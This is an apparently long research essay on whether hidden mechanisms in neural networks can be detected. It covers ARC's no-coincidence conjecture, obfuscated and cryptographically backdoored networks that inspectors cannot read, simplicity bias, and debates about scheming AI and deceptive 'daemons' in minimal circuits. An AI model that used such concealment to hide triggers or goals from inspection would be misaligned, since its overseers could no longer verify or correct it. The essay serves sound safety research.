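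Researchers can sometimes partly explain how networks produce more complex behaviour. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report partly reverse-engineering a network that had learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place. They found activations that represent the planned direction of movement for each square, and mechanisms similar to those of a classic search algorithm that works from both ends of a problem.

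Much of the work on language models concerns tools that break a model's calculations into simpler features. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* tested one of these tools, the cross-layer transcoder, on GPT-2 Small. The task was to judge which numbers are greater than a given one, and Goodfire chose it because researchers already knew how the model does it. GPT-2 Small has about 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards but roughly 290,000 times as many as the network that ARC could not fully explain. Another popular tool is the sparse autoencoder. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists a report by Google DeepMind's interpretability team on the tool's negative results in practical tasks, after which the team gave this research lower priority.

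Even a much better tool could miss a punctured behaviour. An interpretation that reproduced a model's answers on 99.9% of ordinary inputs could leave out a mechanism that matters on one input in 10¹⁵ without any effect on its score. Read's formula is a small example of this problem, since the explanation "it computes x₅₀x₄₉" is correct on all but one input.

Exact mechanisms can be much easier to recognise. In Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network?*, the trading firm describes how a solver approached a puzzle network with about 2,500 linear layers. Near the end, the solver found the expression

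ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1)

For whole numbers, this equals 1 if v = x and 0 otherwise. The network adds up 16 of these results and subtracts 15, so its last unit activates only if all 16 bytes match, which random bytes would do with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. The solver could recognise the check from a few weights but still had to trace the rest of the network to find an input that passed it. An informally obfuscated network would have no such easily recognisable part.

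### Hard for present methods or for every efficient method

Nearly all this evidence concerns what researchers have managed so far, so it could plausibly reflect a lack of good methods instead of any real obstacle. ARC itself thinks the field has put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* also points out that an explanation people can understand is probably much harder to find than one that only a program can use.

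Weights that a person can't read can still be quite easy for an algorithm to analyse for a particular purpose. A large network with random weights, for example, has no design for a person to discover, so reading it would be hopeless. Yet *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives an algorithm that estimates the average output of such a network from its weights, by calculating layer by layer how they transform the distribution of the inputs. The algorithm's guarantee holds on average over random weights, as the width of the network grows.

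Training makes the problem harder. ARC's *Competing with sampling* considers a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the second layer of weights is trained. The method for random networks tracks simple statistics, such as averages and correlations between pairs of units, and drops the more complicated ones. With trained weights, the statistics it drops may be the largest. By late 2025 ARC had made substantial progress on this case but had not solved it, and it is far simpler than a network with every layer trained.

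Failed attempts to analyse trained networks are weaker evidence of hardness than the failed attempts that cryptography rests on. The attempts in cryptography concern precisely defined problems, and cryptographers have proofs that breaking one system would also solve other famous problems. Nobody has shown that analysing trained networks is as hard as any standard problem. Attempts to analyse them are also recent, and people don't agree on what would count as success.

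The AlgZoo challenge is useful partly because it is precise. ARC has published other networks with the same architecture as the 432-parameter one, trained from different random starts, so a method has to do more than fit one set of weights. If capable researchers and AI systems kept failing on networks this small, lack of effort would become a less plausible explanation. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account published by ARC in 2026, an ARC researcher wrote that the team did not fully understand any non-trivial problem about identifying structure and using it to improve an estimate, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

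## The case that every surprising behaviour has an explanation

ARC would take continued failure on small networks seriously because it believes that if a trained network does what a random network would practically never do, some structure in the weights explains it. This belief comes from an observation about mathematics, and ARC has turned a version of it into a precise conjecture. The conjecture bears only indirectly on unrecognisable mechanisms, because an explanation can exist even if no one can find it.

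### Coincidences in the digits of π

Mathematicians are almost certain that π is normal, meaning that every string of digits appears in it as often as in a random sequence. Nobody can prove this, or even rule out that all the digits beyond some point are 0s and 1s. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements*, Gowers (2023) justifies the confidence by arguing that any bias in the digits would have to have a reason, and that nearly every reason one can imagine would make the bias obvious within the first million digits. Tests on far more digits than that have found no bias.

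The first step applies what Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle, that outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. Suppose that 3s made up 11% of the first million digits of pi. A random sequence would contain about 100,000 of them, with a standard deviation of 300, so 110,000 would be more than 30 standard deviations too many. No mathematician would put that down to luck. A convincing informal argument counts as a reason, even if it isn't a proof.

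Some seemingly outrageous coincidences in mathematics have explanations. The number e^(π√163) differs from a whole number by less than a trillionth, although nothing in the expression suggests that it should. Number theorists can explain this by expanding it as a series that begins with the whole number 640320³ + 744 and continues with extremely small terms.

Gowers also suggests that, on average, the greater the coincidence, the easier it is to find the reason. If this were true of neural networks, their most surprising behaviours would tend to be the easiest to explain. But Gowers limits the argument to natural statements, roughly those that mathematicians can formulate without arbitrary constants. A network's weights are a long list of arbitrary constants, so centuries of experience with numbers like π may be a poor guide to them.

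### The conjecture about reversible circuits

Eric Neyman published ARC's conjecture in February 2025. It concerns reversible circuits, in which each gate's output determines its input, so a reversible circuit C on 3n bits permutes the 2^(3n) possible strings. ARC suggests building a random circuit from n² layers of n gates, where each gate computes one of the 40,320 reversible functions on three bits.

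Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. ARC conjectures that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, the verifier, which receives a circuit C and an advice string a and meets two conditions:

- For every C with property P, there is an advice string a, of length polynomial in the size of C, such that V(C, a) = 1.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits C, there is no such a.

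The advice string is the explanation. The verifier must accept it as evidence that C might well have property P, and the second condition prevents the verifier from accepting too easily.

Property P is the outrageous coincidence. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros. If C shuffled strings completely at random, each of these inputs would have a probability of 2^(−n) of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. These events are nearly independent, so the probability that none of them happens is about

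(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n)

For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has one chance in 1,024 of breaking the property. On average 1,024 of them would break it, and the probability that none does is about 10^(−445).

There are around 10^6,400 circuits of ARC's design at this size, so many of them could still have property P by luck. But as circuits get larger, the probability that a given circuit has P by luck falls much faster than the number of circuits grows. For n = 20, there are about 10^56,000 circuits, and each has a probability of about 10^(−455,000), so we should not expect even one to have P by luck.

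Circuits with property P exist at every size. One of them flips all the bits, so an input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n ones. Its structure, a row of 3n NOT gates, explains the coincidence completely. ARC proposes that every circuit with the property has some structure that explains it, however complicated, and that a reasonably short string can describe that structure.

### Versions that failed

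ARC first tried the no-coincidence principle on counting triangles in random graphs. The principle was true there, but for reasons too simple to be of much interest.

The next version was about circuits with n input bits and one output bit, and the coincidence was that the circuit outputs 1 on every input. ARC found two problems with it. Under some of the most natural ways of drawing a random circuit, most circuits give the same output on every input, so the property is not a coincidence. And if random circuits did behave like random functions, the verifier would not need advice. It could run the circuit on 20 random inputs and accept if every output was 1, which would happen by chance for about one in a million circuits.

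ARC then considered circuits that turn 2n bits into n bits and never output all zeros. Testing a few inputs no longer shows whether a circuit has this property, because a circuit without it might output all zeros on only one in 2ⁿ inputs. However, random circuits of this kind don't behave like random functions. Reversible circuits seem to solve that problem too, since computer scientists conjecture that no efficient observer can distinguish random ones of moderate depth from random shuffles.

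### Why the verifier may make mistakes

The 1% allowance matters because a verifier that made no mistakes would settle the famous problem of whether NP equals coNP. NP is the class of questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and coNP is the class for which every "no" has one. An input that violates P proves that C lacks the property, so deciding P is in coNP, and it is also as hard as any problem in that class.

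ARC shows this by construction. For any circuit D that maps n bits to one bit, there is a reversible circuit that takes three n-bit strings (x, y, z), leaves them unchanged if D(x) = 1, and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. An input with z = 0 produces an output ending in n zeros exactly when D(x) = 1, so the new circuit has property P if and only if D never outputs 1. (ARC's footnote states this condition backwards.) Deciding whether a circuit can ever output 1 is the standard hard problem in NP.

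If the verifier rejected every circuit that lacks property P, whatever the advice, then an accepted advice string would prove that the circuit has P. Every problem in coNP would then have short proofs, so NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. ARC doubts it too, but thinks the 99% requirement is much weaker, because the verifier only has to detect that a circuit is unusual in a way that could lead to P.

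For example, suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n. Only 2ⁿ patterns matter, and each has a 2^(−n) chance of violating P, so P holds with probability about 1/e, or 37%. The verifier must accept the circuits that satisfy P, but the unchanged bits may be its only evidence, in which case it would also accept the 63% that don't. These errors matter little because very few random circuits leave a third of their bits unchanged. An explanation in this sense can therefore be a good reason to suspect that a circuit satisfies P even when it doesn't.

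### Wide networks with random weights

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, looked for a version about neural networks. They first had to find networks that behave like random functions when their weights are random. Their answer depends on the activation function σ, the nonlinear function that each unit applies. In a wide, deep network with suitably scaled weights, the outputs for different inputs become nearly independent exactly when σ is nonlinear and

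E[σ(z)] = 0 for z drawn from N(0, 1)

To see why, consider two inputs whose values at some layer have correlation k. If σ has a nonzero average, all the units share that average whatever the input is, which makes the two inputs look more alike at the next layer. Even if k = 0, the next correlation is E[σ(z)]² / E[σ(z)²], which for a ReLU is 1/π, or about 0.32. Further layers raise it to 0.49, then 0.60, and eventually toward 1, so a deep ReLU network responds to almost all inputs in nearly the same way. Subtracting 1/√(2π) from the ReLU makes its average zero, and each layer then multiplies a small correlation by about 0.73. Tanh also has zero average, but GeLU, another common activation function, has a nonzero average.

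Polynomial-size reversible circuits can have exponentially small dependence between outputs, but in a neural network some dependence remains in proportion to 1/width. Making it exponentially small may therefore require exponentially many units. A verifier allowed polynomial time in the size of such a network could try every input, so it would not need advice.

Dunbar and Aaronson's conjecture is about tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs and layers of width n, in which none of the 2ⁿ inputs made of +1s and −1s makes every output negative. This property is meant to be rare, but as published it is not. A given input makes all n outputs negative with probability 2^(−n), so on average one input does so, and if the outputs are nearly independent, about 37% of random networks have the property. The conjecture requires a verifier that accepts all of these networks but rejects 99% of random networks,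 which is then impossible. The natural repair is to look at only the first n/2 outputs. On average 2^(n/2) inputs would make those all negative, so it would be an outrageous coincidence if none did.

Dunbar and Aaronson, who revised their paper in January 2026, are agnostic about whether their conjecture is true. Even a correct version would be about random, untrained networks, which serve as a baseline for what chance can produce when we try to explain a trained network.

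### Attempts to strengthen the conjecture

A verifier that is wrong on 1% of circuits is not very discriminating. In *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Glauber De Bona (2025) shows how to reduce the verifier's errors under an extra assumption.

If the verifier can be persuaded to accept a circuit that lacks property P, the misleading advice and an input that breaks the property together form a short proof of the error. Since deciding P is complete for coNP, there must be an efficient translation f that turns every circuit that can be wrongly accepted into one without the property, and every other circuit into one with it. The improved verifier accepts C only if the original verifier can be persuaded to accept both C and f(C). Circuits with property P still pass both tests, but a circuit C without it now passes only if f(C) is wrongly accepted too.

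De Bona assumes that at least some fixed fraction δ of the wrongly accepted circuits fail the second test. After m rounds, the error is then at most

0.01 · (1 − δ)^m

With δ = 0.1, 88 rounds bring the error below one in a million. If the translation takes time proportional to the square of the circuit's size, each round doubles the exponent in the bound on the verifier's running time, so 88 rounds multiply the exponent by 2^88. The bound is still a polynomial in the size of the circuit, but no computer could run such an algorithm.

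In the discussion that followed, ARC's researchers found the strengthened conjecture plausible but saw no particular reason to believe the extra assumption. They also noted a limit on how little running time such an improvement could require. There are only exponentially many circuits of a given size, so an error rate below one divided by the number of circuits means no errors at all. If the running time grew only in proportion to the number of digits in 1/ε, where ε is the error rate, a verifier with no errors would be efficient, and NP would equal coNP.

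### Objections and the present state of the question

The most persistent objection in the published discussion is that some mathematical facts are true for no reason. An arbitrary small program may stop after exactly 100 steps, and running it may be the shortest way to explain why. Logicians have also proved that some true statements have only extremely long proofs. Some circuits may likewise have property P for no reason.

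Hilton, an ARC researcher, replied that one should count the statements that could have been chosen. Ten bits can specify any of 1,024 statements. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by chance, and none of these needs an explanation. An explanation is needed only when there are more coincidences than expected by chance. ARC chose property P so that, for large n, none are expected. This is a good reply to the example of the program that stops after 100 steps. It is less effective against the real risk to the conjecture, which is that a circuit could have property P for a reason too long or too slow to check.

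Another participant asked why a circuit drawn at random from all those with property P should have a short explanation. ARC had tried this with small circuits, and the reason they had P was always obvious from looking at them. This is encouraging, but almost any view would lead us to expect it in tiny circuits, and nobody knows whether it holds for larger ones.

Nobody appears to have proved or refuted the conjecture about reversible circuits. If NP equalled coNP, a verifier without errors would exist and the conjecture would be true, so a refutation would prove that NP ≠ coNP and hence that P ≠ NP. De Bona leans toward thinking the conjecture false, but concludes that it must be very hard to refute. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to rule out every case of sheer luck. The best realistic outcome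 for its supporters may be a specific verifier that people come to trust because it keeps working.

### Explanations that exist but cannot be found

If the conjecture is true, every circuit with property P has a suitable advice string, but there may be no efficient algorithm for finding that string from the circuit. Gowers illustrates the distinction with a lost telephone, which is easy to recognise but may be hard to find.

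Obfuscation shows that a short explanation can exist even when it is hard to find. Suppose a circuit has property P for an obvious reason, as the row of NOT gates does, and we run it through an obfuscator that makes random choices r. The resulting circuit still has P, but nobody can see why by looking at it. The original circuit and r together are a short explanation. A verifier can rerun the obfuscator with the same choices, confirm that the output matches gate for gate, and then check the original circuit instead. Someone who has only the obfuscated circuit may have no efficient way to recover the original circuit or r.

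Obfuscation of reversible circuits is an especially concrete example. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues propose to disguise such a circuit by making many small random changes to it, none of which alters what it computes. A list of the changes would be an explanation, since anyone who had it could undo them one by one. The method is secure only if nobody can do this without the list. Its security also depends on a new assumption about random reversible circuits, which builds on an earlier conjecture by Gowers.

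Cryptographers' backdoors work in a similar way. In the circuit that Kalavasis and colleagues describe, the company's seed, its keys and the obfuscator's random choices together fully explain the released network. That explanation is short compared with the network, and the company can check it quickly, but the bank's inspectors can't find it. So the conjecture could be true even if hidden mechanisms were common and only their makers held the explanations. If P = NP, a program could efficiently find any advice string that the verifier would accept, but then there would be no cryptographic backdoors.

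The personal account of its research that ARC published in 2026 accepts that analysing finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case if someone had obfuscated them. It proposes following the training process instead. In 2022, ARC had already described finding explanations as probably the main technical risk in its plans, and said there was no simple intuitive reason to expect it to be feasible.

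ARC mainly wants to explain why a trained network performs so much better on its training data than a random network does. Even a complete explanation of that could leave out a strange response to one very rare input. That response might be surprising enough to need its own explanation. Garbled output would not need one, but if the network answered with a detailed and coherent plan, the no-coincidence principle would imply a reason, because random weights would never produce such a plan. However, someone would have to come across the input to notice that there was anything to explain, and with unfindable inputs that may never happen.

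Collisions in frozen random layers are another example. Bogdanov and colleagues show by counting that nearly every such layer must have them. This short, fully convincing argument explains why collisions exist but doesn't help anyone find one.

### If the conjecture is false

If no verifier of the kind ARC describes exists, then every candidate either misses some circuits with property P or accepts more than 1% of random circuits. For some of the missed circuits, even an unlimited search would find no advice that the candidate could use. The property would then be hidden more strongly than anything in cryptography, where the key always exists. ARC writes that if the conjecture failed, it might lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change its research direction. It would first want to check that the failure was not caused by a flaw in the conjecture's wording.

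Dunbar and Aaronson think that if the conjecture is false, that would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common and that people should expect to find them inside AI models. The logic doesn't support a claim that strong, because a few exceptional circuits at each large size would be enough to make the conjecture false, and training might never produce anything like them.

A simple argument rules out some trained networks as exceptions of this kind. Fewer than 1% of random circuits have a description at least eight bits shorter than the circuit itself, because there are far fewer short descriptions than circuits. A verifier can therefore accept any circuit when the advice is such a description and a fast program can expand it into the circuit. An exception would have to be a circuit with property P that no fast program can generate from such a description. The same reasoning would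 apply to a trained network if the training code, random seed and data took up less space than the weights and the verifier had time to repeat the training. For large language models, the data usually take up far more space than the weights, so the argument does not cover them.

Where the argument does apply, an accepted explanation might reveal little. It would show that the network came from a short recipe and is therefore not random, but it would not show how the network behaves on untested inputs.

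## Whether a bias towards simple functions prevents hiding

A network produced by a short recipe is simple in one sense, however strangely it behaves. Neural networks also tend to compute simple functions, which is called simplicity bias. Whether this bias counts against hidden mechanisms, which are elaborate, depends on how simplicity is measured, because cryptographic functions are very simple by some measures and about as complicated as possible by others.

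### Four measures that disagree

Program length is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes a function. No algorithm can calculate it in general, so experimenters estimate it by compressing a list of the function's outputs. Circuit size is the number of gates in the smallest circuit that computes the function. The function's share of weight space is the probability that a network with random weights computes it. Its sensitivity at a given input is the number of single-bit changes to that input that alter the output, and its average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs.

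The table compares four functions that turn 128 bits into one. The gate counts are rough.

| Function | Program length | Gates | Share of weight space | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of all the bits | One line | 500 | Very small | 128 |
| One output bit of a cipher with a fixed key | A short program and a 128-bit key | Tens of thousands | Unmeasured, presumably tiny | 64 |
| Lookup table with random entries | 2¹²⁸ bits | 2¹²¹ | Zero for nearly every table | 64 |
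| Majority vote of the bits, a smooth classifier | One line | 1,000 | Probably much larger | 9 |

Parity needs fewer gates than majority but is 14 times as sensitive. The cipher and the random table are equally sensitive, although the table needs a vastly longer program.

Every pseudorandom function of n bits must have an average sensitivity extremely close to n/2. Otherwise, an observer could distinguish it from a truly random function by repeatedly choosing a random input, flipping one random bit, and checking whether the output changes. For a truly random function, the output changes half the time. A strong preference for low sensitivity would therefore exclude pseudorandom functions, while a preference for short programs would still allow them.

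### Random networks with seven inputs

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) directly measured how much of weight space different functions occupy. Its networks had seven Boolean inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one Boolean output. In a sample of random networks, simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. If all 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions were equally likely, such a sample would practically never contain the same one twice. A function's probability was related to the size of its smallest Boolean expression and to two measures of sensitivity.

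Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, found a way to vary the strength of the bias. They used networks with ten layers of 40 tanh units, whose bias weakens as the random weights get larger, and drew 100 million sets of weights. With the smallest weights, the probability of a function f fell roughly as

P(f) ~ 2^(−K(f))

where K(f) is its complexity, estimated by compressing its 128 outputs. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2ᴷ, so the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. With weights eight times as large, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. Even so, most random networks computed complex functions, because there are so many more of them.

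Mingard and colleagues then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 possible inputs. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit each training set perfectly, and a learner that picked one of them at random would do no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. When the target was simple, the more strongly biased networks generalised much better. They usually learned a function simpler than the target, while the less biased ones usually learned a more complex one. Both kinds did badly on very complex targets.

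Training produced roughly the same functions as drawing random weights and keeping those that fit the data. The share of weight space that a function occupies is therefore evidence of how likely training is to produce it, at least in small networks.

But these experiments can't distinguish a bias towards short programs from a bias towards compressible outputs. The full list of outputs of a seven-bit function is only 128 bits long, the same length as a typical key, so there is little room for functions that look random but have much shorter programs. Pseudorandom functions with longer inputs have both properties. Because compression programs are efficient algorithms, they can't distinguish these functions from truly random ones and would rate both as equally complex. Nobody knows whether the share of weight space that pseudorandom functions occupy reflects their short programs or their random-looking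 outputs.

### Architecture and transformers

The bias towards simple functions depends on the network's design. *Neural Redshift* (2024) measured the complexity of the functions computed by networks with random weights, using the functions' frequencies, the order of the polynomials needed to describe them, and their compressibility. It traced the bias to common components such as ReLUs, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and layer normalisation (which rescales the values inside the network). ReLU networks kept their bias at any depth and with weights of any size. Other activation functions made the bias adjustable, and one unusual way of parametrising the network removed it entirely. A weaker bias can help networks learn complex functions such as modular arithmetic.

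For transformers, most of the evidence is about sensitivity. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) reviews findings that transformers are biased towards functions with low sensitivity and have a stronger bias towards simplicity than LSTMs, an older kind of network for sequences. It also reports that, in tests on inputs longer than the training examples, transformers appeared to have learned the shortest RASP program that fits the data. RASP is a language designed to describe what transformers compute.

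*Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) proposes an alternative to average sensitivity as a measure of simplicity, which disturbs all parts of the input at once instead of one at a time. If noise flips each of 128 input bits with probability 1%, the correlation between the outputs before and after is about 0.87 for majority, 0.28 for a good cipher and 0.08 for parity. Parity is therefore less simple than the cipher by this measure too.

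The theorem in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* goes beyond averages, because it counts the strings at which no single-bit change affects the output. With L layers of width D, a random transformer almost surely has at least

N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

such strings once the input length N is large enough. For a transformer with the 12 layers and width of 768 found in GPT-2 Small, this is about N²⁷. Nearly all random functions have far fewer, so the theorem excludes them in the limit.

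A bias towards simple functions does not exclude all pseudorandom functions. Suppose we change a pseudorandom function to output 0 whenever the first half of its N-bit input contains at most one 1. If the first half of an input is all zeros, flipping any single bit now leaves the output unchanged. There are 2^(N/2) such inputs, far more than N²⁷ when N is large. The function is still pseudorandom, because an efficient observer would practically never try an input on which it has changed.

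The theorem also has little bearing on inputs of realistic length. It excludes even the function that copies the first bit, yet transformers in the same paper learned that function reliably at moderate lengths. The paper's experiments are more informative. Random transformers were heavily skewed towards zero sensitivity under all four ways of drawing the initial weights, and the bias persisted after training.

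Together, these results are good evidence that an ordinary transformer will not behave like a pseudorandom function on most of its inputs. But it may still not compute the intended function. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) reports that simplicity bias can keep transformers from learning the true function when the training data are noisy.

### A rare exception hardly registers

A backdoored network behaves normally on nearly every input, so its average sensitivity can be almost unchanged. Changing a function's output at one input alters the sensitivity there by at most n, and at each of the n neighbouring inputs by 1. If f and f\* disagree on a fraction ε of all inputs, their average sensitivities therefore differ by at most

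2nε

For inputs of 1,000 bits and ε = 2⁻⁴⁰, this is less than 2 × 10⁻⁹. Noise stability and any other measure that averages over ordinary inputs have the same limitation. For instance, *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) measures how much of a model's sensitivity comes from the lowest quarter of the frequencies in an image. A strange response to a few images that nobody tests would not affect the result.

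This weakens an argument against sudden changes in behaviour that Belrose and Pope (2024) make in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They point out that networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, while a scheming AI system, which behaves well until it has a chance to gain power, would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle cues.

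A bias towards simple functions is some evidence against hidden mechanisms if the cues are common, or if training prevents sharp changes everywhere. But a function with low average sensitivity can still change sharply near some inputs. Ordinary image classifiers have this bias too, yet tiny adversarial changes to an image can change their answers.

### What hiding costs in gates

A preference for small circuits would disfavor a hidden mechanism more directly. Comparing a 128-bit input with a stored value takes at least 127 gates, and a check based on a cipher takes tens of thousands. Neither check improves the network's performance on training data, so either one would use capacity that the task could have used.

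Obfuscation makes circuits larger. In *Lower Bounds on the Overhead of Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, Lu, Mazor and colleagues prove that an efficient obfuscator must add at least on the order of s/log s gates to some circuits with s gates and several output bits, unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm. One earlier construction roughly doubles the length of the circuit's description. If training always found the smallest circuit for a task, it would therefore remove this kind of obfuscation.

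However, the guaranteed increase in size is a small fraction of a large circuit. For a billion gates, s/log s is about 3% of the total, multiplied by a constant that may itself be small. Ordinary training also doesn't reward a network for having fewer gates. Engineers fix the number of layers and units in advance, so a network that leaves half its units idle is no smaller than one that uses them all. Weight decay favours small weights, but a network with small weights can still be a large circuit. The capacity a hidden branch takes up matters only if the network is short of it.

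### How extreme compression hides a function's origin

Pressure towards small circuits can also help hide things. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010, first presented in 2001), Barak, Goldreich and colleagues prove in one line that indistinguishability obfuscators exist if they are allowed unlimited time. Given a circuit C, the obfuscator outputs the first circuit in dictionary order among all circuits of the same size that compute the same function.

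The obfuscator then produces exactly the same output for any two circuits of equal size with the same behaviour, so no observer can tell which one it started from, even with unlimited time. The argument also works if the obfuscator picks the first of the smallest circuits with the same behaviour. Lu and colleagues use this version to show that obfuscation would need no extra gates if NP problems were easy.

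The full-key and punctured-key circuits in Christiano and colleagues' construction, for example, compute the same function, so compressing both as far as possible would make them identical. Similarly, a fully compressed neural network would not show whether its function came from a simple algorithm or from many special cases. It might also be very hard to read, since the separate modules and repeated parts that help a reader often require extra gates.

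Compression here hides how a function was made. This kind of hiding is closest to an unrecognisable mechanism, and it does not make strange inputs harder to find.

### What the smallest circuit gives away

The method does not hide anything that the chosen circuit itself reveals. *On Best-Possible Obfuscation* (Goldwasser and Rothblum, 2007) points out that a small equivalent circuit can reveal a great deal.

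Suppose a function outputs 1 only on a single 128-bit trigger p. A cryptographer could hide p with a one-way permutation π, a one-way function that never sends two inputs to the same output. The circuit would store π(p) and check whether π(x) equals it, so recovering p would require inverting π. But the smallest circuit for the same function combines the 128 input bits with 127 AND and OR gates and perhaps a NOT gate. Anyone who traces those gates can read off p, so compressing the first circuit into the smallest one exposes the trigger.

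A signature check has too many valid triggers to list. But if each message has only one valid signature, a circuit can check a signature by recomputing it with the private key. If this takes fewer gates than the public check, the smallest circuit might contain the private key, so compression could expose the key.

An efficient obfuscator offers a better guarantee than the smallest-circuit method. Goldwasser and Rothblum prove that anything an efficient observer learns from the obfuscator's output could also be learned from any other circuit of the same size and behaviour, because someone with that circuit could run the obfuscator on it and study the result. This argument fails for the smallest-circuit method, which nobody could run because it has to search through all possible circuits.

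Kalavasis and colleagues' proof would fail for the same reason. It relies on a circuit containing a check that can never succeed. An efficient obfuscator hides the fact that the check is useless, but complete compression would delete the check, and the resulting circuit would probably be visibly smaller than the backdoored one.

There is no sign that training finds the smallest circuit for a function. Finding the minimum size is NP-hard when the function is given as a complete table of inputs and outputs with several output bits, a result that Lu and colleagues build on. Zhong and colleagues also found that networks learn a variety of algorithms for modular addition, whereas complete compression would have left only one. Real networks retain information about how they learned a function, which an inspector may be able to use.

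### Deceptive mechanisms in minimal circuits

Researchers have also debated whether the smallest circuit for a task could be deceptive. In the 2018 post *Open question*, Christiano asked whether it could be a "daemon", a program with aims of its own that performs the task well only because this serves those aims. He suspected it could not, because if the program reasons about whether to perform well and always concludes that it should, a smaller circuit could skip that reasoning and just perform the task.

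Obfuscation makes this hard to prove. The most obvious proof would give a procedure for turning any circuit that contains a daemon into a smaller one that does the task without it. No efficient procedure can do this if the daemon is cryptographically obfuscated. A smaller circuit may still exist, since the obfuscator presumably started from one, so the claim could be true even though this proof fails.

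*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* argues that they can be, under certain assumptions. Suppose the smallest circuit for a large family of tasks works by searching for a good strategy for each task and then following it. If the search finds a deceptive strategy for even one task, the whole family can be combined into a single larger task whose smallest circuit is sometimes deceptive. One critic objected that the circuit could store the strategies instead of searching for them. The reply was that the stored list would grow with every new task, while the search procedure would stay the same size.

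A circuit like this would produce the deceptive strategy only while working on the relevant task, rather than storing it in the weights. An inspector would therefore have to find that task or work out what the search would produce. The argument gives no reason to think either would be computationally hard.

The same post distinguishes short programs from fast ones. A program that does a powerful search for strategies to serve some simple aim may be very short, so a preference for short programs might favour deception. But a deceptive program must keep checking whether training is over, which takes extra time or gates.

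### Counting keys

Far more functions behave strangely on rare inputs than don't, but that doesn't mean training will probably produce one of them. Belrose and Pope show this by applying the same kind of counting to a network trained to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. The network learned to add, even though more than 10^430,000,000 functions fit those examples and almost all of them are useless on new sums.

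Several people replied that one should count weight settings instead of functions. A simple function leaves many of the weights free to vary, so more settings produce it, and counting settings therefore already favours simple functions. A post from May 2026, *counting arguments in ai safety*, uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate that the answer can depend on what one counts. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4, depending on how one chooses the chord.

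For neural networks, weights are the natural choice, because training starts from random ones. Suppose that shares of weight space do follow program length, as 2^(−K). A clean function has a program of K bits, and a version with a hidden check needs c more bits for the check and 128 for its key. Each such version has a share of about 2^(−(K + c + 128)), but there are 2¹²⁸ possible keys. Together they have a share of

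2¹²⁸ · 2^(−(K + c + 128)) = 2^(−K) · 2^(−c)

A longer key makes each keyed version rarer, but it also allows proportionally more keys, so its length doesn't affect how common the keyed versions are in total. The added complexity of the check does make them rarer. If describing the check takes 1,000 bits, all the keyed versions together are about 10³⁰¹ times less common than the clean function, and ordinary training data would not reduce that difference.

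A function with an inexact exception might take only a few more bits to describe than the clean function, or even fewer if the intended behaviour on rare inputs is complicated. Simplicity bias would then do little to prevent the exception and could even favour it. But an exception with such a short description might also be easy for an algorithm to find, unless the rest of the network's computation obscures it.

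## Whether a record of training can stand in for the secret key

If the rest of a network's computation obscures an exception, examining the finished weights may not reveal it. ARC wants to track the network's structure as gradient descent builds it. A second program would record that structure while the training program runs, and a third would use the record to predict how the finished network behaves. In the punctured-function construction, a defender who holds the original key can recognise the altered circuit. ARC hopes that a training record can serve the same purpose for a network that has no key.

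The weights determine everything the network does, so an analyst with unlimited time would learn nothing more about its behaviour from the training record. The record can only save time, so it matters most for mechanisms that an analyst could not, in practice, recognise without inside information.

### The matching sampling principle

The usual way to measure how often a network does something is to run it on random inputs and count. This takes about 10¹⁸ runs if the behaviour occurs on one input in 10¹⁸. ARC gives an example in which knowing the network's structure makes the estimate much quicker. Suppose an output is catastrophic exactly when it meets three conditions, and each condition holds for one input in a million. If we can tell from the network's structure that the conditions are independent, we can multiply their rates to get the probability of a catastrophe, 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶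 = 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring the three rates takes only about three million runs.

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that an estimate based on structure can always do at least as well as sampling. Let M_θ(c, x) be the output of a network with weights θ, where x is a random input and c is a second random input called the context. For every architecture M there should be an estimator G, and for every θ an explanation π at most a constant times as long as θ, such that for every tolerance ε:

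- G(θ, π, c, ε) takes at most a constant times as long as running the network 1/ε² times.
- E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x M_θ(c, x)]
- G is mechanistic.

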